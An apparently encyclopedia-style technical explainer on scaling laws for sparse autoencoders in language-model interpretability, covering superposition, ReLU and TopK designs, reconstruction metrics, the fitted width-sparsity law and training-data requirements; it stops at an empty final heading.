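# Scaling laws for sparse autoencoders: reconstruction error, downstream loss and feature recovery

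## What is a sparse autoencoder, and how is its quality measured?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of another neural network, usually a large language model. It rewrites a snapshot of that activity, a long list of numbers, as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Unlike the raw numbers, the dictionary entries often mean something to a human reader. For example, one might be active on Korean text and another on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

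The network under study is called the subject model, and each dictionary entry is called a latent. The largest dictionaries hold tens of millions of latents and take a lot of compute to train, so since 2024 researchers have fitted scaling laws to them. These are short formulas that predict how the error will fall as the dictionary or the compute budget grows. Developers of language models already used such formulas to plan their training runs. But people build sparse autoencoders to find out what a model represents, and much of the topic concerns how well the error measures their success at that.

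### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a vector of fixed length *d*, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers like because it takes little compute to study, *d* is 768. Each layer also contains hidden units, the neurons of its MLP (multilayer perceptron). All of these intermediate numbers are called activations. A sparse autoencoder can work on any of them, but the main scaling studies of 2024 used the residual stream.

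A feature is a property that the subject model itself represents, such as the language of a passage. Researchers usually assume the linear representation hypothesis, under which each feature is a direction in activation space and the activation at a token is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* (Lee, 2024) describes the activations of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet as sums of vectors for concepts as different as immunology and coding errors.

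If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, 768 numbers could hold at most 768 features. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks get round this limit by using directions that are only almost at right angles. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) interpret recent evidence as supporting this hypothesis. Because the directions are not exactly at right angles, features interfere with each other. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives the example of two neurons that hold five concepts, where "dog" and "heart" together might come out as "apple". If the five directions are evenly spaced round a circle, neighbours are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers at 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) along each neighbour. In 768 dimensions, two random directions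 typically overlap by only about 0.04, which does little harm as long as few features are present at once.

If features outnumber dimensions, a dictionary that lists them needs more entries than the activation has numbers, which is why the dictionaries are so wide. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained dictionaries with 131,072 latents on GPT-2 small, about 170 for every number in the activation.

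Superposition also offered an explanation for an older puzzle, why individual neurons often respond to several things that seem unrelated. An article on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If networks use the same neurons to represent unrelated features, the neuron is the wrong unit to study. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) recounts how this reasoning led the field to learned dictionaries.

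In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for such neurons. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the essay doesn't significantly change the big picture and defines a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found across 23 open models that larger models need more neurons on each token, but a smaller share of their total.

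That argument is mostly about MLP neurons, so it casts somewhat less doubt on dictionaries trained on the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, still expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater.

### The autoencoder, written out

The older design uses a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest alone. For an activation *x* and a dictionary of *n* latents,

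$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The first equation is the encoder. It turns the *d* numbers of *x* into *n* latent activations *z*, most of them zero. The second is the decoder: each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one latent, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of those directions, weighted by *z*, plus a constant. Training adjusts the matrices and the bias terms *b* to minimise

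$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

which is the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, the sum of the latent activations times a coefficient λ. What researchers want is few active latents, but a count moves in jumps and gives gradient descent nothing to follow, so the penalty uses their sizes instead.

Halving every entry of *z* and doubling every column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ would halve the penalty as written but leave the reconstruction unchanged. Early versions prevented this by fixing the length of each column at one. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describe a setup that lets the column lengths vary and multiplies each latent's penalty by the length of its column.

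The TopK autoencoder drops the penalty. It keeps the *k* largest latents and sets the others to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2$$

The decoder is the same as before, but the researcher picks the number of active latents directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it. A third design, JumpReLU, gives each latent its own learned threshold, keeps values above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero.

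In a toy example with *d* = 2, the input is *x* = (1, 2) and four latents have directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The biases are zero, and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, so it produces 1.0, 2.0, 2.2 and 0.4. With *k* = 1, TopK keeps only the third latent, and the reconstruction is 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.32, 1.76). Subtracting this from *x* leaves (−0.32, 0.24), a squared error of 0.16.

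With only the third latent active, at value *z*, the squared error is 0.16 + (2.2 − *z*)², which is lowest at *z* = 2.2. Adding an L1 penalty with λ = 0.4 moves the minimum of the total loss to *z* = 2.0, which raises the squared error from 0.16 to 0.20. This effect is called shrinkage, because the penalty pulls every active latent towards zero, including those that should be active.

With *k* = 2, a good encoder could reconstruct *x* exactly (1.67 of the third latent plus 0.67 of the second), because two directions are enough to build a vector of two numbers. Similarly, at full size, reconstruction becomes trivial as *k* approaches *d*, so Gao and colleagues claim their joint law for width and sparsity only for small *k*.

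### The metrics

Width, *n*, is the number of latents in the dictionary. Sparsity is the number of latents active on one input. A TopK autoencoder fixes this number at *k*. In the other designs it varies between inputs, so sparsity is given as an average, called L0.

Normalised MSE (mean squared error) is the reconstruction error divided by the error of a baseline that always predicts the mean activation. In the toy case, if the mean is zero, the baseline error is 1² + 2² = 5 and the normalised error is 0.16 / 5 = 0.032. Researchers average both errors over many tokens before dividing. A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and a value of 1 means the autoencoder does no better than the baseline.

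The spliced-in loss is the subject model's next-token prediction loss when the activation at the chosen layer is replaced with its reconstruction and the remaining layers run as normal. Unlike MSE, it depends on whether later layers use the directions in which the reconstruction is wrong, so a small error may raise it a lot and a larger one may not raise it at all. Some papers report the fraction of loss recovered, where 0% is the loss after setting the activation to zero and 100% is the loss of the untouched model. Gao and colleagues prefer to report the share of the subject model's pretraining compute that would train a model with the same loss as the spliced-in one.

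A dead latent is one that has not activated over a long run of tokens, usually 10 million. It counts towards *n* but contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so a dictionary with many dead latents has an effective width smaller than *n*.

Anthropic published these figures for three ReLU dictionaries trained on the residual stream of a four-layer model, each with 131,072 latents:

| L1 coefficient λ | Active latents (L0) | Normalised MSE | Loss recovered |
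|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82 | 0.095 | 95.7% |
| 5 | 33 | 0.163 | 90.4% |
| 10 | 9 | 0.255 | 83.9% |

The width is the same in every row, yet the error grows by a factor of 2.7 because the stronger penalty leaves fewer latents active. An error figure therefore means little unless the sparsity is also reported, and a curve of error against width is only informative if sparsity is held constant. This is hard to do with an L1 penalty. Anthropic mentions cases where training twice as long with half as many latents changed the MSE and the L1 term by under 1% but cut L0 by 30%. TopK avoids the problem because it sets the number of active latents directly. The error also depends on which activations are reconstructed. At λ = 5, a dictionary of the same width on the MLP of a one-layer model had a normalised MSE of 0.066 with a similar L0 (39), well under half the figure for the residual stream.

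### Reconstruction as a proxy

Nothing in the training loss refers to features. It rewards a small error with few active latents, and whether a latent matches anything that the subject model represents is a separate question. (Many papers call the latents themselves "features", which makes the gap easy to overlook.)

Gao and colleagues point to a limiting case, an infinitely wide dictionary with *k* = 1. Such a dictionary can have a latent at every point of the activation space, so it reconstructs any activation perfectly by looking up the matching entry. But it explains nothing, because an active latent only identifies where the activation was. In the toy plane, if 360 latents are spaced one degree apart around the circle, some latent is always within half a degree of any activation. The normalised error at *k* = 1 is then below 0.0001, against 0.032 with the four latents above, even though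 the 360 latents were placed without using any structure in the data.

Real dictionaries are far from this limit. For activations that point in all directions equally, the error of a lookup table falls as 1/*n*² in a plane but only as *n* to the power −2/(*d* − 1) in *d* dimensions. At *d* = 768, halving the error would take roughly 2³⁸³ times as many latents. So a real dictionary that halves its error with a far smaller increase in width must be capturing some structure in the activations, though not necessarily the features that the model uses.

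A wider dictionary can reach a lower MSE more easily because each active latent carries more information. Identifying one latent among 32,768 takes 15 bits, and identifying one among 16 million takes about 24. This is why Gao and colleagues say that comparing MSE across widths is "not a fair comparison".

Anthropic treats its training loss as a helpful proxy for usefulness, but warns that the link is imperfect and may break down at sufficient scale. In the same updates, Jack Lindsey set the activation of single latents in a four-layer model to zero, or doubled it, and compared the damage to the model's loss with that from other disturbances. The latents mattered significantly more than chance would predict, a result he calls preliminary. It suggests that the directions have a real effect on the model's output, but does not show that they are the units the model computes with.

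### Power laws, exponents and floors

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by some factor always multiplies the other by a corresponding factor, whatever the starting point. For error and width the usual form is

$$L(n) = A\,n^{\beta} + e$$

where β, the exponent, is negative and *e*, the floor, may be zero. Without a floor the law is a straight line on log-log axes, and β is its slope. At β = −0.30, ten times as many latents halve the error. At β = −0.10 they remove only about a fifth of it, so an exponent closer to zero means slower progress.

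The floor is the error that remains however wide the dictionary gets, and whatever lies above it is the reducible error. The invented numbers below use an exponent of −0.30 throughout:

| Width *n* | Error, no floor | Error, floor of 0.10 | Log-log slope from the row above, with floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.400 | 0.500 | |
| 10,000 | 0.200 | 0.300 | −0.22 |
| 100,000 | 0.100 | 0.200 | −0.18 |
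| 1,000,000 | 0.050 | 0.150 | −0.12 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.025 | 0.125 | −0.08 |

With the floor, the reducible error still halves from row to row, but the total flattens out. This could easily be missed if the largest dictionary had 100,000 latents. A straight line through the first and third rows has a slope of about −0.20 and predicts an error of 0.08 at ten million latents, which is below the floor. Over a short range of widths, a power law with a shallow exponent and no floor can fit the points about as well as one with a steeper exponent and a floor.

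Gao and colleagues say they were initially unsure whether there should be an error floor at all. Adding one substantially improved their fits of error against both compute and width, and their law for GPT-4 includes one. They tentatively suggest that unstructured noise in the activations causes the floor.

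## How does reconstruction error fall as the dictionary gets wider?

Gao and colleagues fitted a law to GPT-4 in 2024 in which the error falls as a small power of the width, towards a floor. With 32 latents active on each token, doubling the width removes about 11% of the error above the floor, and halving that error takes about 71 times as many latents. With 256 active latents, halving it takes 16 times as many. Researchers have since fitted similar curves to other models and other kinds of activation, but few had enough widths to test whether the form of the law is right.

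### Training to convergence

A dictionary can have a high error because it is too narrow or because its training stopped too early. To isolate the effect of width, Gao and colleagues trained each dictionary to convergence, the point after which more tokens hardly lower the error. The error at convergence is roughly the lowest their training method can reach at that width, even with unlimited compute. They also fitted a second law for the lowest error reachable with a given compute budget, regardless of whether the dictionaries had converged.

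The activations came from layer 8 of 12 in GPT-2 small, and from a layer five-sixths of the way through models of the GPT-4 family. The researchers centred each activation and scaled it to length one, so that every token counts equally. Otherwise the first token of a text would count far too much, since at most layers of GPT-2 small its activation is more than ten times as long as the others. They used texts of only 64 tokens. Later tokens were harder to reconstruct, so the same dictionaries would probably have higher errors on long documents.

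The measured curve depends heavily on the learning rate. The largest rate at which training still converges shrinks as 1/√*n*, so a dictionary four times as wide needs a rate half as large. Using one learning rate for all widths would therefore distort the measured curve through poor tuning alone. The best rate for training to convergence is also about a quarter of the best rate under a compute limit. Gao and colleagues searched for good rates at small widths and extrapolated to large ones. They warn that some individual fits are noisy, especially for GPT-4, because the search was coarse. Batch size mattered less. On GPT-2 small, different batch sizes converged to the same error once the other settings were right.

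Gao and colleagues plot their joint fit for GPT-4 dictionaries with *k* = 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512. The width axis has marks at 10,000 and 100,000 latents and ends before a million. Their best-known dictionary, with 16 million latents, is not in the series because they lacked the compute to train it to convergence. The law's predictions for a million latents or more are therefore extrapolations.

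### The joint law

The fitted law has six coefficients:

$$L(n,k) = \exp(a + b_k \log k + b_n \log n + g \log k \log n) + \exp(z + h \log k)$$

Here *L* is the normalised MSE, the logarithms are natural, and the values for GPT-4 are *a* = −0.50, *b*ₖ = 0.26, *b*ₙ = −0.017, *g* = −0.042, *z* = −1.32 and *h* = −0.085. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, regroup the terms in a way that is easier to read. With β for the exponent, as before, their version is

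$$L(n,k) = A(k)\,n^{\beta(k)} + B(k), \qquad \beta(k) = b_n + g \log k$$

where $A(k) = e^{a}k^{b_k}$ and $B(k) = e^{z}k^{h}$. At any fixed sparsity this is the power law with a floor from the previous section. What is new is that the size of the reducible error, its exponent and the floor all change with *k*.

The exponent is the sum of two parts. The first, *b*ₙ, is the whole exponent at *k* = 1 and is close to zero, at −0.017. The second comes from the interaction term *g* and adds about −0.029 with each doubling of *k*. At *k* = 32 it reaches −0.146, which brings the exponent to −0.163. Widening the dictionary therefore reduces error much more when many latents can be active at once. One plausible reason is that a wider dictionary mostly adds rarer and more specific latents, which are seldom among the *k* active latents when *k* is small.

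The floor depends weakly on *k* and on nothing else. Doubling *k* lowers it by about 6%. Researchers disagree about whether the floor represents something that no dictionary could explain.

At realistic dictionary widths, increasing the number of active latents, *k*, always lowers the error, even though the positive *b*ₖ would raise it on its own. The interaction term has the opposite effect and outweighs *b*ₖ once the dictionary has more than about 490 latents, far fewer than any dictionary in the fit.

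To work the law for *k* = 32 and *n* = 131,072, take log *k* = 3.466 and log *n* = 11.78. The two terms are

$$\exp(-0.50 + 0.901 - 0.200 - 1.715) = \exp(-1.514) = 0.220$$

$$\exp(-1.32 - 0.295) = \exp(-1.615) = 0.199$$

so the law gives an error of about 0.42, a little over half of it reducible. The same calculation at other widths gives:

| Width *n*, at *k* = 32 | Reducible error | Floor | Total | Floor's share of the total |
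|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.308 | 0.199 | 0.507 | 39% |
| 131,072 | 0.220 | 0.199 | 0.419 | 47% |
| 1,048,576 | 0.157 | 0.199 | 0.356 | 56% |

The published coefficients are rounded to two significant figures (three for *z*), which alone could change these totals by about 0.01. The last row is also just outside the fitted range.

Each row has eight times as many latents as the one above. The total error falls by 0.09 in the first step and by 0.06 in the second. At 131,072 latents, the floor makes up almost half of the total error, so the slope of the total is only about −0.085, half the fitted exponent. Doubling the latents again would remove 11% of the reducible error but less than 6% of the total. This matters when comparing exponents between papers, because a fit without a floor measures the slope of the total.

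The effect of sparsity at a fixed width of 131,072 is as follows:

| Active latents *k* | Exponent | Reducible error removed by one doubling of width | Width factor that halves it | Reducible error | Floor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | −0.163 | 11% | 71 | 0.220 | 0.199 | 0.419 |
| 128 | −0.221 | 14% | 23 | 0.159 | 0.177 | 0.336 |
| 256 | −0.250 | 16% | 16 | 0.135 | 0.167 | 0.302 |
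| 512 | −0.279 | 18% | 12 | 0.115 | 0.157 | 0.272 |

Raising *k* reduces error much more easily than widening the dictionary does. Starting from 131,072 latents and *k* = 32, quadrupling the number of active latents lowers the error from 0.42 to 0.34, while making the dictionary eight times wider lowers it only to 0.36. But this comparison is unfair to width because, as discussed earlier, the information each latent carries also matters. Quadrupling *k* adds more than a thousand bits, while the wider dictionary adds only 96, or 3 for each active latent. Quadrupling *k* also leaves a human reader with 128 latents to interpret on every token, and sparsity is meant to keep that number small.

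The law's error for each *k* comes from dictionaries trained at that *k*, so the table doesn't give the error of a dictionary trained at *k* = 32 and then run with *k* = 256. Gao and colleagues found that when *k* is raised after training, the error keeps falling slightly past the training value, then gets substantially worse. They describe this as a kind of overfitting to *k*. Training on a sum of the losses at *k* and 4*k*, with the second given an eighth of the weight, fixed the problem but slightly raised the error at *k* itself.

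### Why TopK has a steeper curve than ReLU

At 32,768 latents, TopK reaches a lower error than ReLU at equal sparsity. Gao and colleagues then varied the width while holding the number of active latents at 128, and found that error also falls faster with TopK, so its advantage grows as the dictionary gets wider. They estimated the ReLU errors in this comparison by interpolating between dictionaries trained at several L1 penalties, because no penalty produces exactly 128 active latents.

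Dead latents don't explain the difference. The ReLU dictionaries had about as few of them as the TopK dictionaries, or fewer.

Shrinkage explains some of the gap in error between ReLU and TopK dictionaries. The researchers measured its effect with a method they call refinement. After running the encoder, they kept the decoder and the choice of active latents fixed and searched for the positive activation values that minimise the error. In ReLU dictionaries the best values were on average higher than the encoder's, which is what shrinkage would cause. In TopK dictionaries the corrections were smaller and went up about as often as down. Refinement noticeably lowered the error of both designs but closed only part of the gap. The rest must come from which latents the encoder selects and which directions the decoder has learned, since refinement changes neither.

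Shrinkage explains the gap at one width better than it explains the difference in slope. If shrinkage multiplied the error by the same factor at every width, the ReLU curve would be higher but just as steep. To flatten the curve, shrinkage has to add a roughly fixed amount of error while the rest of the error falls. Suppose that ten times the width takes the TopK error from 0.40 to 0.20, and that shrinkage adds 0.05 at both widths. The ReLU error then goes from 0.45 to 0.25, and the slope drops from −0.30 to about −0.26. A roughly fixed addition seems likely, because the penalty still shrinks 128 active latents however well their directions fit the data. But the penalty needed to hold sparsity at 128 may itself change with width, and this explanation of the slope is untested because the published refinement results plot error against sparsity, not width.

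Other designs avoid shrinkage too. Gated autoencoders calculate separately which latents are active and how strongly they activate. At 32,768 latents, they reached about the same error as TopK. ProLU, which is closely related to JumpReLU, improved on ReLU but did somewhat worse than TopK.

### Where the law stops working

The law contains *n* and *k* but not *d*, the number of dimensions in the activation, so it can't be right once *k* gets close to *d* and reconstruction becomes trivial. At *k* = 10,000, its error floor is still 0.12.

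On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues saw the breakdown begin around *k* = 256 and become clear at *k* = 512, two-thirds of the model's 768 dimensions. It appears to happen because a different kind of solution becomes competitive. A dictionary can learn the *k* directions along which the activations vary most and use nearly all of them on every token, much as principal component analysis does. This works poorly when *k* is 32, because 32 fixed directions miss most of what distinguishes one token from another, but 512 fixed directions miss little of it.

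To detect such solutions, the researchers measured the average firing rate of the 768 most frequently active latents in each dictionary. At *k* = 512, many latents were dense, meaning that they were active on a large share of tokens. The curves of error against *k* bend at about the same point, and the error becomes much less sensitive to width. This fits the explanation, because a dictionary that uses the same few hundred directions for every token gains little from extra latents. The researchers also found, anecdotally, that the dense latents were noticeably harder to interpret.

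Narrow dictionaries are more prone to this. With 2,048 latents and *k* = 512, a quarter of the latents are active on each token, so the average latent can't be usefully sparse. With 131,072 latents and *k* = 32, only 0.02% are active.

The GPT-4 fit still includes *k* = 512. GPT-4's activations presumably have many more dimensions than GPT-2 small's, so 512 is probably a much smaller fraction of them. The limit on the law depends on the ratio of *k* to the number of activation dimensions, *d*, so a limiting value of *k* found in one model doesn't carry over to another.

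### Fits to other activations

Error falls with width even on random vectors, which have no structure to learn, but far more slowly than on real activations. Gao and colleagues trained the same kind of dictionary on random Gaussian vectors with 768 dimensions and got an exponent of −0.04 at *k* = 32. On the activations of GPT-2 small, which have the same number of dimensions, the exponent was about −0.26. Doubling the width therefore removes about 3% of the error on the random vectors and 16% of the reducible error on the activations.

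O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted width laws to text embeddings rather than a model's internal state. A text embedding is a single vector that summarises a whole passage, and search engines use such vectors to find similar documents. They used an OpenAI embedding model to turn the abstracts of 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 machine learning papers into vectors of 1,536 numbers each. They then trained TopK dictionaries on each collection separately, at five widths from 3,072 to 12,288 and four values of *k*. Their law has no floor, so the last column below gives the slope of a straight line through the GPT-4 law's total error at the narrowest and widest of these dictionaries, which is a fairer comparison than the GPT-4 exponents.

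| *k* | Astrophysics abstracts | Machine learning abstracts | GPT-4 law over the same widths, floor included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | −0.12 | −0.13 | outside the fit |
| 32 | −0.13 | −0.14 | −0.10 |
| 64 | −0.15 | −0.17 | −0.12 |
| 128 | −0.13 | −0.18 | −0.14 |

The agreement is fairly good, given how different the activations are, though the embedding curves are slightly steeper in most cases. O'Neill and colleagues also report that the exponent becomes more negative as *k* increases, as it does for GPT-4. This holds throughout for the machine learning abstracts, but for astrophysics the exponent returns to −0.13 at *k* = 128. The likely reason is noise, since the error in that series rises from 0.1033 at 4,608 latents to 0.1048 at 6,144, even though a wider dictionary could match a narrower one by leaving its extra latents unused. The team trained every dictionary for about 13,200 steps,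 regardless of width, rather than to convergence.

This data can't show whether the reconstruction error for embeddings has a floor. The widest dictionary is only four times as wide as the narrowest, and over that range the error falls by 14% to 22%. The straight lines fit well (R² above 0.93 in every case), but a curve with a floor can look just as straight over a short range, as the invented numbers in the previous section showed.

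*Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (Menon, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) uses the smallest subject models in this literature, two-layer transformers trained on three artificial languages: matched brackets of two types, arithmetic expressions with the operator first, and a simple fragment of English. The activations had 128 dimensions and the dictionaries had 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 latents. After 5,000 training steps, the error of the TopK dictionaries fell as a power of their width, and the paper plots such fits for four ways of normalising the data.

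So a power-law decline doesn't require a large model or natural language. It would be risky to conclude much more, because there are only four widths, training stopped after a fixed number of steps, and the narrowest dictionary has no more latents than the activation has dimensions. Some of the TopK dictionaries also used *k* = 128, which is as many active latents as there are dimensions and far from the small-*k* regime.

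### Has the law held up since 2024?

Secondary literature has largely accepted the 2024 law as given. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law* (2025), a survey of scaling laws across machine learning, repeats the law and its restriction to small *k* but adds no measurements. The broadest new test came in May 2026, when Zaher and colleagues refitted the law to 844 dictionaries from Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on every layer of the language models Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

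Most of this data can't test whether the form of the law is right. At 62 of the 68 layers, the analysis uses only two widths, 16,000 and 65,000 latents in the smaller model and 16,000 and 128,000 in the larger one. At a given sparsity, a power law can fit any two points exactly. The researchers therefore used a version without a floor at these layers, and fitted the full law with its floor at the other six, where Gemma Scope has at least three usable widths and up to seven in all.

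The exponents vary a lot between layers. The Gemma exponent is within about 0.03 of the GPT-4 value of −0.181 at *k* = 50 and five-sixths of the way through each model, the depth that Gao and colleagues used in GPT-4. Zaher and colleagues call the match suggestive and note that it rests on a single layer. They attribute the remaining difference partly to the missing floor, which makes any exponent look shallower.

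The match is weaker than it seems, because only the Gemma slope includes a floor. Adding both terms of the GPT-4 law at *k* = 50 and drawing a straight line between the widths used for Gemma gives a slope of about −0.10. The Gemma slope of roughly −0.15 is then clearly steeper than GPT-4's, although it looked slightly shallower in the direct comparison.

Some of that may be due to training, because the training budget for the Gemma Scope dictionaries depended on width. If the wider ones got more training, that would also lower their errors and make the slope too steep. Zaher and colleagues therefore present their exponents as a description of this set of dictionaries, not of what each width could reach at convergence.

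The error levels can't be compared between the two studies either. Zaher and colleagues divide the squared error by the squared length of each activation instead of by the error of the mean-activation baseline. They also leave out the most extreme tokens because a few unusually long activations distorted the averages.

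## How much training data does a wider dictionary need?

Gao and colleagues (2024) found that, on GPT-2 small and GPT-4, a dictionary ten times as wide needs about four times as many training tokens to converge. They say this trend must break at some greater width, because each latent learns from fewer tokens as the dictionary grows. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, found that most of the tokens can be repeats, but the number of different activations among them has to grow roughly in proportion to the width.

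### One budget for width and training length

The encoder has to calculate a value for every latent to determine which ones are active. The compute per token is therefore proportional to the width, and the compute for a whole training run is proportional to the width times the number of tokens. On a fixed compute budget, doubling the dictionary's width halves the number of tokens it can train on. A dictionary that is too narrow stops improving long before the budget runs out, while the latents in one that is too wide are still poor when it does.

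Koriagin and colleagues' measurements show both problems. They trained dictionaries of four widths on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta. The design was BatchTopK, which keeps the largest latents across a whole batch of tokens, so that 32 are active on the average token. The table gives their best explained variance, which is essentially one minus the normalised MSE, for each width and number of training tokens:

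| Latents | 128 million tokens | 640 million | 1.28 billion | Lost by cutting 1.28 billion to 128 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.639 | 0.652 | 0.653 | 0.014 |
| 32,000 | 0.661 | 0.680 | 0.681 | 0.020 |
| 64,000 | 0.665 | 0.700 | 0.703 | 0.038 |
| 128,000 | 0.673 | 0.711 | 0.720 | 0.047 |

The narrowest dictionary has learned nearly all it can after 640 million tokens. Doubling the training data to 1.28 billion tokens adds less than 0.001 for that dictionary but 0.009 for the widest, which may still be improving at the end of training. Extra width also helps less when training is short, since eight times as many latents add 0.067 after 1.28 billion tokens but only half as much after 128 million.

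Training 16,000 latents on 1.28 billion tokens takes as much compute as training 32,000 on 640 million, and the wider dictionary does much better (0.680 against 0.653). But 128,000 latents trained on 128 million tokens reach only 0.673, although that run used a fifth less compute, so the comparison slightly favours the 32,000-latent dictionary. The best split between latents and tokens shifts towards more latents at four times the compute, where 128,000 latents on 640 million tokens beat 64,000 on 1.28 billion.

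### Anthropic's sweeps

In April 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team treated this trade-off as a routine tuning problem. They trained dictionaries on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer, varying the number of latents and training steps while holding the learning rate, batch size and other settings fixed. For each compute budget, they looked for the number of latents and steps that gave the lowest loss.

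Their loss was the MSE plus five times the L1 term, so it measures reconstruction and sparsity together. Losses with different L1 coefficients aren't comparable, but the team found qualitatively similar results with other coefficients, and also when they replaced the L1 term with the number of active latents. L0 can change a lot while this loss changes little, so the split that minimizes the loss may not be the best one at a fixed sparsity.

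The team then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, as Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The best width and the best number of training steps both grew approximately as powers of the compute budget, and the width grew somewhat faster. Compute is proportional to the product of the two, so their exponents must add up to one, and the exponent for width is a little above a half. With ten times the compute, the best split therefore has somewhat more than 3.2 times as many latents and somewhat fewer than 3.2 times as many steps. Templeton and colleagues warn that the width may not keep growing faster than the number of steps at larger budgets.

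"Scaling Monosemanticity" gives no exponents and leaves the units off some plots because Sonnet is a proprietary model. Other groups can therefore use its method, but they can't read off how much data a wider dictionary needs. Anthropic's April update had already recommended that they run their own sweeps, since the details probably depend on the model, the layer and the training settings.

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. They used the scaling analysis to set the number of training steps for the widest one. They also used it to find a narrow range of learning rates, then chose the one with the lowest loss. About 65% of the latents in the widest dictionary were dead by the end of training, so its effective width was far below the planned width.

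### Tokens to convergence

The best split of a compute budget between width and training tokens usually leaves a dictionary short of convergence. Researchers who want the best dictionary at a given width need to train it to convergence. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens this takes grows with the width $n$ as about $n^{0.6}$ on GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ on GPT-4.

A dictionary ten times as wide needs 4.0 times as many tokens to converge on GPT-2 small and 4.5 times as many on GPT-4. Total compute rises by a factor of 40 to 45, because each token also takes ten times as much compute. Gao and colleagues think researchers would ideally stop training somewhere between the compute-optimal number of tokens and the number needed for convergence.

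These exponents are rough, partly because the search for learning rates was coarse. They are also averages over several values of *k*. The number of tokens needed depends on how close a dictionary's error must be to its final value to count as converged.

The average latent gets fewer training examples as the dictionary widens. A TopK latent normally learns only from tokens on which it is active, and the average latent is active on a fraction *k*/*n* of them, so a training run of *T* tokens gives it about *Tk*/*n* examples. If *T* grows as $n^{0.6}$, this number falls as $n^{-0.4}$, so a latent in a dictionary ten times as wide gets only 40% as many examples.

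The trend has to break because, with any exponent clearly below one, a wide enough dictionary would leave the average latent with almost no examples. Gao and colleagues note, however, that an infinitely wide TopK dictionary with their starting weights needs no training, because some of its random directions already match any activation. That would allow an exponent very slightly below one, but the effect grows so slowly with width that they don't expect it to matter in practice.

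In existing dictionaries, the average latent probably has plenty of training examples. OpenAI's dictionary with 16 million latents trained on 40 billion tokens, or about 2,400 tokens per latent. With 32 latents active per token, the average latent would have about 76,000 examples. A rare latent that activates once in ten million tokens, which is about the threshold for counting as dead, would have only 4,000. A shortage of data would therefore probably affect the rarest latents first and might barely change the average error.

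### Why wider dictionaries learn more slowly

Lower learning rates may account for most of the growth in tokens. Under the 1/√*n* rule for the largest workable rate, a dictionary ten times as wide needs a learning rate about 3.2 times smaller. If its weights must move about as far as those of the narrower dictionary, training takes about 3.2 times as many steps and, at a fixed batch size, 3.2 times as many tokens. That gives an exponent of 0.5, a little below the measured 0.6 and 0.65. The estimate is rough because it ignores how often each latent is updated.

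Templeton and colleagues also found that the best learning rate falls approximately as a power of the compute budget, and they extrapolated this trend to choose rates for their large runs. But their earlier sweep over widths and training steps had used a single rate. The sweep on the four-layer model did too, and Anthropic cautioned that tuning the rate together with width and steps might change the trends. If the single rate suits narrow dictionaries best, for example, the sweep underestimates the best width.

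The same doubt applies to the Llama dictionaries in the table above. Koriagin and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 0.0003 at every width, although the 1/√*n* rule would make the rate 2.8 times smaller for 128,000 latents than for 16,000. The problem may be smaller here because their schedule lowers the rate almost to zero during training, while Gao and colleagues derived the rule with a constant rate.

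Published default learning rates don't carry over well between training setups. In April 2024 Anthropic suggested 0.00005, with 2,048 or 4,096 activations in a batch. By January 2025 its default was 0.0002, with batches of 32,768 and JumpReLU instead of ReLU. The team still used scaling laws to set the learning rate and the number of steps.

### Repeating the same activations

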